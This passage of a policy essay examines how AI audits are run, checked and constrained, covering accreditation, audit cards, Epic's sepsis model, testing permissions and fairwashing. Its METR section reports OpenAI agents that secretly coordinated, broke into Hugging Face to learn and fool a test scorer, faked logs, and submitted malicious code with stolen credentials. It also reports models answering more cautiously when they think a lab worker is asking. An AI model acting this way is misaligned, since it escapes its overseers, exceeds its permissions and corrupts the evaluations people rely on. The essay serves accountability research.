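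Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot because nobody had forced it on OpenAI, but agreed that it does not meet Altman's pledge. Apollo did secure the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can judge its findings in light of the access it had.

More access may also make auditors less independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the Forum's member organisations have close ties to the AI industry through their funders and staff. For example, the head of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes a hypothetical evaluator who receives a lucrative job offer from the company during the evaluation and fears that a critical report would end both the offer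 and any future invitations. Bak-Coleman argues that the Forum's independence standard, AEF-1, misses pending job offers and cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage.

Past ties do not prove that an evaluator's findings are biased, and people who understand frontier models well will often have worked for the companies that build them. The concern about future access is harder to answer. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally, but an organisation that only does embedded evaluations needs companies to keep letting it in. Goyal and colleagues describe a spectrum with a few embedded evaluators who have significant access at one end, and many outsiders who have more independence but less access at the other.

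Bak-Coleman compares embedding to the use of resident inspectors at US nuclear plants. Those inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a plant's owner can't send them away over an unwelcome report. OpenAI, however, could decline to renew its pilot.

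## The case for common standards and accredited auditors

No body like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the rules for most AI audits or decides who may conduct them. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, September 2026) reports that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves.

Some people regard the lack of common standards and accredited auditors as the main defect of AI auditing, ahead of limited access. An auditor who can read every weight in a model may still be incompetent, or may have been hired for being lenient, and readers of the report usually can't tell. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) make this case in *Outsider Oversight*. They compared US audit systems for company accounts, nursing homes, organic food, children's toys and other areas, then looked for research on which arrangements work. They warn that a third-party audit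 may be no different in practice from an internal one if the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may examine, and has few duties after receiving the results.

New York City's rules for hiring software go a little further by specifying figures that an audit must contain and excluding auditors with ties to the tool. But Raji and colleagues criticised the city council's proposal for not explaining how anyone would select or vet the auditor, and an auditor with no ties to the tool may still be incompetent.

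### How other fields check their auditors

A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water typically needs accreditation, which is formal recognition by an authorised body that it is competent and impartial. Assessors from that body visit the laboratory and examine its equipment, staff and records. They also usually expect it to take part in proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends portions of the same sample to many laboratories. Each laboratory measures its portion without knowing the right answer, and the organiser scores the result:

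z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / σ

The assigned value is the organiser's best estimate of the true amount, and σ is the spread the organiser considers acceptable. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a laboratory that scores 3 or above, or −3 or below, must find out what went wrong.

An organiser could test auditors of hiring tools in the same way, by building a tool with a known gap of 0.10 in selection rates and letting ten auditors query it. If each auditor sends 1,250 applications per group and the rates are near one half, the standard error is about 0.02, and the organiser might set σ to that value. An auditor who reports a gap of 0.12 would then score 1 and pass, while one who reports 0.17 would score 3.5, which chance alone would rarely produce. Goyal and colleagues trained synthetic classifiers, which suggests that such tools can be built.

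AI auditing has no established test of this kind. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the US standards agency has started evaluating models on blind datasets, but the program tests models, not auditors.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects financial audit firms. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created it in response to the case of Enron, an energy company that overstated its profits by $1.5 billion and paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for consulting as well as audits. Raji and colleagues cite one study in which the board's inspections improved audit quality by prompting weaker auditors to leave the market. In another, auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it could not. That comparison is imperfect because the auditors it could not inspect mostly worked for foreign companies and may have differed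 in other ways. The board also encourages firms to fix deficiencies by not publishing those they correct within 12 months.

The evidence on who pays auditors is stronger. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool rather than by the firm they audited. The trial also assigned auditors at random and rechecked some of their readings, so payment may not explain the whole effect. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to pick a lenient one. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before.

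Auditors' competence also matters. Food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and in a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent. Raji and colleagues found some form of accreditation in every audit system where the audited party chooses and pays the auditor. This suggests that regulators consider accreditation necessary, but doesn't show that it works.

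### A clearinghouse and a roadmap

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a new federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards, under direct government oversight. Developers would pay fees to finance the system, and the clearinghouse would assign the auditors, so a developer could no longer choose a lenient one. Garcia and Siegel Singh want the government to supervise private auditors partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions will erode the independence of federal agencies that could otherwise do the testing.

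Neutral assignment directly addresses the problem of the lenient car inspector. But the fees are opt-in, so a developer that expects a bad result could presumably stay out unless a law or its customers required an audit. As a federal body, the clearinghouse would also be exposed to some of the political pressure that worries the authors. It would check auditors, and its standards would determine whether they examined a company's procedures, the behaviour of its models, or both.

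Another plan, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, would have an independent nonprofit run a pooled fund. To qualify, assessors would need good internal security and a record of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults).

The UK government has treated the problem largely as one of building an industry. It uses "assurance" to mean ways of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the UK assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, and predicts that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI fall.

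The number of companies is a poor guide to how much independent checking there is. The department acknowledges that third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market, and BSI, the British standards body, notes that AI developers themselves provide many of the services. The roadmap was published by a government that left office in 2026. It is a plan for supporting the market and does not certify a company's procedures or a system's behaviour.

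### Certifying the management and the certifiers

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records that an organisation uses to run its AI work. A company can hire a certification body to check whether it meets the standard, and an accreditation body, such as ANAB in the United States or UKAS in the UK, checks the certification body.

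In July 2025, ISO (2025) published a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, with extra requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. According to iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, the requirements cover impartiality, conflicts of interest, financing and auditors' technical competence. Certifiers had started work before these requirements existed. Sensiba, an assurance firm, dates ANAB's first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to September 2024.

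This is the most developed answer so far to the question of who checks the auditor, but it mainly concerns procedures. Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool has a policy of testing for sex bias every quarter. A certifier can confirm that staff ran the test, recorded the results and acted on any failure. But if the test uses only nursing applications, the vendor can follow its policy and keep its certificate even though the tool discriminates against women applying for engineering jobs. Similarly, a language model developer could follow a well-documented process for testing dangerous abilities but use prompts that fail to reveal them.

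The certificate therefore does not validate the test. A buyer can still learn things from it that outputs rarely show, such as whether anyone at the company must respond when the tool fails a test. A buyer who wants to know how the tool treats women also needs a test of the tool.

### Audit cards

A cheaper reform is for auditors to disclose, in a standard form, what they did. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose six headings:

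- who the auditors are
- what they evaluated
- how they evaluated it
- what access and resources they had
- how they were chosen and paid
- who reviewed the work

Auditors would also state their assumptions, justify their choices and acknowledge the limits of their findings. For the hiring tool, a card might state that the auditor sent 400 invented applications, saw only the decisions and received a fee from the vendor.

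Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier models, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside organisations. They scored each heading 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators examined, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the organisation chose and paid the evaluators. Seven reports gave some information about access and resources, and none gave a full account. No report stated which changes to the model would make its findings obsolete.

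Of the 21 laws, guidelines and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, only two required or recommended that evaluation reports disclose the auditors' access and resources. Some evaluators have since disclosed more about the conditions they work under, as Apollo Research did for its work at OpenAI, so the 2025 scores may understate current practice.

An audit card helps a reader judge an audit of procedures or behaviour, but does not itself check either. It is useful only if the auditor fills it in honestly, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that such disclosures are hard to verify. A complete card can also describe a poor audit. Under their scoring, a report that openly stated and justified a complete lack of review would get full marks for review.

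### The AICPA and AIUC certification

AIUC-1 certification involves testing how a system behaves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025 for AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as sending emails or changing files. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls, an annual audit and quarterly technical retests. Schellman, the first audit firm accredited by AIUC, says the tests use thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents.

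AIUC runs these tests and issues the certificate, while an outside firm collects other evidence and writes the report. BSI, for example, offers to audit a company's policies, processes and operational controls for the scheme. The certificate covers both behaviour and procedures, so a buyer has to find out which kind of evidence supports each part. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements.

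In October, Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that AIUC had partnered with the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants. Their joint offering pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an examination in which licensed accountants assess an organisation's controls over its information systems. SOC 2 mainly concerns procedures. Ten days after Bramwell's report, Umesh (2026) reported in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the AICPA was consulting on revisions to the SOC 2 criteria.

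Quarterly retesting is an improvement on an annual audit, because vendors change their agents often. But a vendor that releases an update every week will release about a dozen between tests. Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so buyers should ask for the latest retest and check its scope. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product to submit and which of its tools and data to include.

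AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies it certifies. Zeltser compares AIUC with the credit rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, took payment from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC loses money when a certified agent causes a loss.

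The reply is somewhat persuasive for losses that the insurance covers, but much less so for unfair treatment by an agent that never leads to a claim. An insurer can also respond to risk by raising its prices instead of improving the test. The AICPA brings an established profession to the scheme, but someone outside AIUC would still need to check that its scenarios catch known faults.

### Firms that sell what they recommend

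Many people calling for accredited auditors work for companies that would profit from them. In the Fortune article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that the White House accord of September 2026 calls for outside assessors without defining who qualifies. Desai wants minimum qualifications, transparent methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of assessors' work. Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, as Fortune disclosed. Desai also calls the AICPA and AIUC offering a promising step, and Schellman earns money from AIUC-1 audits.

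Other advocates have similar interests. BSI promotes ISO/IEC 42006 and sells certification to ISO/IEC 42001. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* describes a report in which the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart present AI assurance as a new opportunity for their profession. PwC UK (2025) launched independent assurance for AI systems alongside its existing advice on managing AI risks.

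None of this makes the argument wrong, and some of what these firms recommend could reduce their own business. Desai, for instance, says that readers should scrutinise the objectivity of a firm that assesses controls it helped to design. Not all of the argument's supporters sell these services. Miles Brundage, whose proposals for frontier audits include accreditation, founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes auditing standards but, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, performs no audits.

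The commercial interest is a better reason to look closely at the details, since established firms gain from requirements that only they can meet. Raji and colleagues also cite a study in which financial auditors tended to do worse audits when clients were willing to buy other services from them. In another study, car emissions testers with more to sell were more likely to pass vehicles that broke the limits. An oversight board could therefore forbid auditors from selling advice to the companies they audit, one of the powers Raji and colleagues suggest for it.

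### Whether standards would freeze immature methods

The main objection is that standards written now would lock in methods that don't yet work well. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed the user worked at an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve this. If an official standard had approved reading a model's reasoning as the way to check for this behaviour, auditors could now follow the standard correctly and still miss it.

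Even a good standard test can leave out an important question for years. Raji and colleagues point out that NIST's regular face recognition tests did not measure demographic differences until after Gender Shades, an outside audit of commercial face-analysis software. Auditors who only had to repeat the official test would have had no reason to check for those differences.

Research on detailed rules is mixed. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that overly detailed accounting standards encourage auditors to tick boxes instead of developing their skills. But they also cite a Belgian study in which more rule-based procedures reduced errors and made auditors more independent. Detailed rules may help most where auditors already know which methods work. Auditors are closer to knowing this for selection rates in hiring than for deception by a language model.

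Supporters of standards can reply that disclosure and competence should come first. An audit card is useful whichever test the auditor ran, and rules about payment and conflicts of interest don't depend on the method either. Approved methods can also change. The Tech Policy Press plan allows for this, and AIUC updates its standard every quarter. But with frequent updates, two vendors certified six months apart may have passed different tests.

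The reply is convincing for disclosure but less so for competence, because certifiers have to know what good work looks like before they can certify it. For hiring tools, an organiser can plant a gap and see which auditors find it. An organiser could also plant a fault in a language model, but there is no agreed set of examples of deception that arose on its own, with known right answers, to test auditors against.

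Without such a sample, an accreditation body would have to rely more on qualifications and experience. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. But the studies of professional licensing that Raji and colleagues cite suggest that stricter entry requirements alone may not help much. Several found that changing the requirements for accountants had no meaningful effect on quality, and another found that stricter licensing of dentists did not improve patients' average outcomes.

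Strict requirements could also worsen the shortage of auditors. *Ecosystem Requirements*, from the US government agency NTIA, describes a "substantial gap" between the demand for experts in responsible AI and the number available. Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation through a professional body to government licensing partly for this reason. An accreditation body could begin with auditors of hiring tools, whom it can test against known answers. It could require auditors of language models to disclose their methods and access while researchers work out how to test those auditors.

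## The case that vendor control and secret methods defeat accountability

Even an accredited and competent auditor can examine only what the company allows. Some critics conclude that audits may shield companies. A company that chooses the auditor, sets the scope, grants the access and can edit the report may get a favourable finding without anyone lying. It can then show that finding to customers, regulators and courts.

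Suppose the hiring tool selects 56% of men and 42% of women, an impact ratio of 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. Because of sampling error, an honest audit with 200 applications per group would pass the tool about 27% of the time. If the vendor commissions five such audits and can withhold any it dislikes, it has a 79% chance of getting at least one passing result to publish (1 − 0.73⁵). Requiring the vendor to publish every audit it commissions would solve this, whereas better auditors would not, since all five did their work correctly.

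Companies can also gain control because customers and auditors depend on them. A customer may be unable to inspect or replace a system it has bought, and an auditor may need the developer's permission to test one. Sometimes the test is secret, or the auditor relies on another company's model to score the answers.

### The hospital sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and doctors often struggle to recognise it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was proprietary, so a hospital that wanted to know how well it worked had to trust Epic's information sheet or compare the scores with what happened to its own patients.

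Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers measured 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It also raised alerts for 6,971 patients, about 12% of whom had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case.

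Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and ignored scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The study is therefore poor evidence that Epic misreported its results, but good evidence that a buyer could misunderstand them, because an alert is much less useful once a doctor has begun treatment.

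Other hospitals mostly found the same problem. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined results from 11 sites and got an AUROC of 0.65. Results varied widely, though. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range. Patel and colleagues also found that Epic's figure was close to theirs for its model predicting when patients will deteriorate (0.80, against their 0.79), but much higher for its end-of-life model (0.89, against their 0.76).

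In 2022 Epic released a second version of the sepsis model that addressed earlier criticisms and let hospitals adjust it to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) tested it on about 227,000 hospital encounters in four health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. These results largely supported Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, although the paper's cited source for those figures was a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from Epic.

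The hospitals' dependence on Epic still limited the test. Ideally, the researchers would have run both versions silently, so that alerts couldn't influence the doctors whose orders helped define a sepsis case, but the hospitals relied on the models for care. The researchers also followed Epic's advice to ignore early scores for patients who had no blood count yet, which excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. That was reasonable, since Epic warns that those scores are unreliable, but a hospital should know that the AUROC doesn't cover those patients.

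### Vendor lock-in

By August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original sepsis model. They could have switched it off or tried a competitor's, and Wong and colleagues name three other sepsis models with generally better reported results. Replacing the whole records system is much harder. *A problem of Epic proportion* (Abulibdeh, Crowson and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost for a large health system at hundreds of millions of dollars to more than $1 billion. Hospitals are also more than five times as likely to exchange patient data if they share a vendor, so a hospital that leaves Epic may find it harder to get records from its neighbours.

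Abulibdeh and colleagues also note in Epic's defence that hospitals chose it after comparing it with alternatives, that customers rate it highly, and that any complex system is expensive to replace. This suggests that many hospitals are content with Epic, but a bad audit still threatens a vendor less if its customers can't easily leave. Lock-in had not made Epic indifferent to its reputation, though, since it improved its sepsis model after outsiders criticised it.

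Many hospitals can't or don't repeat Michigan's work. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, hospitals named their records vendor as a source of predictive models more often than any other (74%). *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that 70.7% of hospitals using such models in 2024 had evaluated the accuracy of all or most of them, and 56.9% had assessed bias. Hospitals reported this themselves and could presumably count a brief check as an evaluation. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* warns that some hospitals adopting AI quickly may not be equipped to oversee it.

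US hospitals will also lose a source of information on 28 December 2026, when a federal rule ends a disclosure requirement for vendors of certified records software. Since January 2025, these vendors have had to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool they offer, including its training data, validation and known risks. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives the government's reasons for ending the requirement: clinicians rarely opened the disclosures, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and other rules cover safety. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports expected savings of $1.55 billion. The federal health technology office (ONC) argues in the rule itself, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that lower barriers will increase competition and give healthcare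 providers more choice.

Nonalgorithmic replies that the main readers were always the hospital staff who buy and oversee software, not bedside clinicians. That seems right, and it considerably weakens the first reason. More competition would help, but hospitals may wait a long time for it, since Epic won nearly 70% of their decisions on records systems in 2024.

### Permission to test

The terms of service for public chatbots commonly forbid users to reverse-engineer the model or to get around its safeguards, which auditors try to do when they look for jailbreaks. Companies have a real reason for such terms. Goyal and colleagues note that people can use ordinary query access to extract training data or train a competing model on the answers.

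A company can also use the terms to shut out a critic. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising through a browser extension that volunteers had installed. Facebook said the project broke its terms and endangered users' privacy, while the researchers said Facebook was silencing them. Whichever account is right, Facebook was able to decide whether research about itself could continue.

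### METR's six days at OpenAI

Auditors who need internal records must negotiate for much more than a user account, as METR did when it investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms METR negotiated alongside the findings. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research joined them under contract.

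The team agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, including which models took part and how the agents reasoned. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI also chose the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded similar message boards that agents had used in training since May, and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The team could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes.

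According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had proposed a much broader investigation into whether particular training runs had caused such behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months, and that narrower investigations could establish basic facts sooner.

The investigators could not query the main model, an unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. The team had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems. OpenAI had a right to redact, but it had agreed from the start that the team could describe the general terms of the work. It also limited quotations of the agents' raw reasoning to 30 snippets. The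 team's private report had contained more than 100, so the team paraphrased some of the others.

The team still established a great deal that an auditor with query access to OpenAI's public models could not have reconstructed. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had built inside a software repository. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main goal was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents made the log show one command while they ran another.

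On its first two visits, the team worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited it back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, selected by a simple search for use of the message board. The team traced a random sample of 100 messages to their authors and concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. OpenAI had planned a visit of only two days, so these findings depended heavily on its willingness to extend the work.

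OpenAI also published its own report. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew and lacked self-reflection about the company's decisions and safety culture, while METR's was far more revealing. Outsiders therefore added information that the company had not provided. But they explained what the agents did and could not judge whether OpenAI's managers had taken reasonable care, which is the question accountability largely depends on.

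The agreement may also have affected the report's wording. Wijk and colleagues took no fee, but they say they worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. They say this worry influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive conclusions. Their admission is a reason to trust them, but it is also direct evidence that a company can influence an auditor without paying or threatening anyone.

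One reader, commenting on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* posted on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI, not the investigators, for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

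### Secret questions and scoring rules

When a test is secret, readers have to trust whoever holds the questions and answers. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a record score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the work, and later explained that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on them. There is no public evidence that it broke the promise, but outsiders could not check. Although this was a benchmark result rather than an audit, an auditor who relied on the same problems would have had the same difficulty.

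Hidden scoring rules can mislead readers even if the questions are public. OpenAI's agents took ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Within hours, they worked out how to compute the flags without using the flaw. They inferred from the paper describing ExploitGym that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for ways to fake the evidence. Wijk and colleagues learned that OpenAI had not implemented that check, and that the computed flags would have earned a pass. A reader who saw only the score from OpenAI's set-up could not have known whether the agent had used the flaw or computed the flag.

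### Using another company's model as the judge

Auditors often use a language model to grade a chatbot's answers, because people can't read tens of thousands of them. The auditor then depends on whoever supplies the grader. Suppose a grader marks 300 of 10,000 answers as harmful, and the supplier replaces it with a version that marks 450 of the same answers. If the auditor tests the chatbot again with the new grader, the chatbot may seem to have become worse even though it hasn't changed. The auditor can detect this by saving the old answers and grading them again with the new grader. But if the supplier has withdrawn the old grader, nobody can rerun the original audit exactly.

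METR's team depended on the company it was investigating for this work too. It analysed the transcripts with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free credits. OpenAI's cybersecurity filters initially interfered with the analysis, and the team needed OpenAI to turn them off. OpenAI also raised the team's processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute.

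The model made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time. It missed a large amount of data for one chart and reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked for a second review, the model suggested that the first review might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission.

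About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model the team used for its analysis. The team saw no sign of deliberate deception in the analysis but could not rule it out. The team could not have studied so much material in six days without AI help. Running a second company's model on a sample of the transcripts might have caught some of the model's errors, if OpenAI had been willing to let outside software read them.

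### Leaks, trade secrets and paid auditors

Defenders of private tests point out that developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, so a model may have seen the answers to a public test. This is a good argument for hiding questions from developers. NIST, for example, hides its face photos from them but publishes its error measures and results. The argument doesn't justify letting the company under test own the questions or hiding how the scorer works. Publishing how the scorer works is also risky, though, since OpenAI's agents spent days trying to fool a check they had read about.

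Companies also have a legal right to protect trade secrets, and a redaction doesn't prove that they are hiding misconduct. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. One of the redactions they mention covered how OpenAI had trained and used the main model, which an investigator of root causes would need to know. The sensible compromise is to let investigators see such material and report whether it affects their findings, without making it public. METR's team did roughly this within its narrow scope.

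Goyal and colleagues suggest another compromise, in which a company that won't reveal a model's internals offers the auditor more queries or computing power instead. In their experiments, extra data and computing power helped more with measuring unfairness than with detecting lies or manipulated answers, so this compromise would better suit an auditor of hiring software.

Defenders also compare paid AI audits to financial audits, which investors find useful even though the audited company pays for them. But financial audits come with protections that most AI audits lack. The law requires public companies to be audited, and professional standards govern what the audits cover, so a company can't limit its auditor to 18 days of the year's accounts. An auditor who can't get enough evidence must qualify the opinion or decline to give one, and investors see that. The comparison therefore supports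 paid AI audits only if similar rules apply to them.

### Would the proposed remedies help?

An independent body could keep the test questions secret and run the test itself, as NIST does for face recognition. This would have avoided the problem with FrontierMath. For a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers, the independent body would need new questions for each round.

Secret tests can also contain faults that nobody outside notices. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit through the intended flaw. People who keep a test secret should therefore let outside experts inspect it in confidence, and should publish questions after retiring them.

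Hospitals can test a vendor's model on patients who arrive after the vendor has trained it, so the test data can't have been used in training. Wong and colleagues tested Epic's second model this way, using patients treated after each site had adjusted and installed it.

A hospital could write the 31 disclosures into its contract with the vendor and ask for them again after each update, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. It should also secure the right to export every score and publish its results. With the scores and patient outcomes, it can test the model even if the vendor never explains how the model works. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study used a common method and pooled their results without sharing patient data, so smaller hospitals could perhaps do the same with help. A small hospital has little bargaining power with Epic, though, so it would do better to negotiate as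 part of a group.

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, is a much more powerful customer. It is running a pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In the first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors, which are paid partly from savings on denials. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests and human review raised the share to 84%, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests the AI had not. Medicare did not announce the demands, and the public learned of them only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. A customer's right to inspect a system may therefore do little for the people the system affects unless they can also see the results.

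A legal safe harbour would prevent companies from suing good-faith researchers or closing their accounts for tests that follow agreed rules, such as reporting dangerous flaws privately first. Researchers in the US currently have only partial protection. Some who wanted to test job websites for discrimination using fictitious profiles challenged the main federal anti-hacking law. In 2020 a court held that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under that law, but the websites could still close the researchers' accounts or sue for breach of contract. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but its definition of that research covers security flaws, not bias.

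A safe harbour would have helped in a dispute like the one at New York University, but not in investigating OpenAI's unreleased research model, which outsiders couldn't access. Someone must also distinguish researchers from people who falsely claim to be testing a chatbot when they ask it for dangerous instructions. An independent body should make that decision, because if the developer makes it, researchers still need the developer's permission.

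The randomised trial of environmental auditors gives unusually good evidence for paying auditors from a common pool. The proposed federal clearinghouse would pay them this way. For AI, the pool would have to cover computing as well as salaries, or auditors would still need gifts like the $400,000 in credits that METR received.

METR's worry about future invitations had nothing to do with a fee, so a fund would not have removed it. A law that required developers to admit investigators after a serious incident could, if it defined such incidents broadly enough. California already requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify. The law's definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and OpenAI's agents were being tested at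 the time.

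## Can a company falsify its answers to an auditor?

A developer that is legally required to admit auditors might still answer them dishonestly. If the bank's hiring tool favours men, the vendor can repair it, or leave it alone and report a few extra women as selected whenever an auditor asks. Researchers call it fairwashing when a company gives an auditor fairer answers than its system gives real users.

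To falsify its answers, a company has to know which queries come from the auditor, and it often does. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) notes that regulators currently have to notify a platform before they audit it. A company may also build a separate interface for audits, where every query comes from an auditor. Someone who tests a public chatbot anonymously is much harder to identify, which is an advantage of testing without permission.

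### Why one source of answers is not enough

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, by Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, proves that an auditor who has only the company's audit interface can't detect fairwashing. Suppose the company knows the auditor's queries and how the auditor will measure fairness. If its real system would pass, the company answers honestly. If the system would fail, the company instead sends a set of answers to the same queries that would pass. Such a set must exist, because otherwise every company would fail on those queries and asking them would be pointless.

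The auditor now holds the same data that an honest company with a fair system might have sent, so no calculation on that data can tell the two cases apart. Sending more queries to the same interface doesn't help, because the company controls those answers too. The audit is therefore evidence only of how the interface responds, not of how the tool treats applicants.

The proof assumes a company that is willing to lie and can plan all its answers together. It doesn't show that companies actually do. The result holds even if the auditor is careful, so accrediting auditors wouldn't solve the problem.

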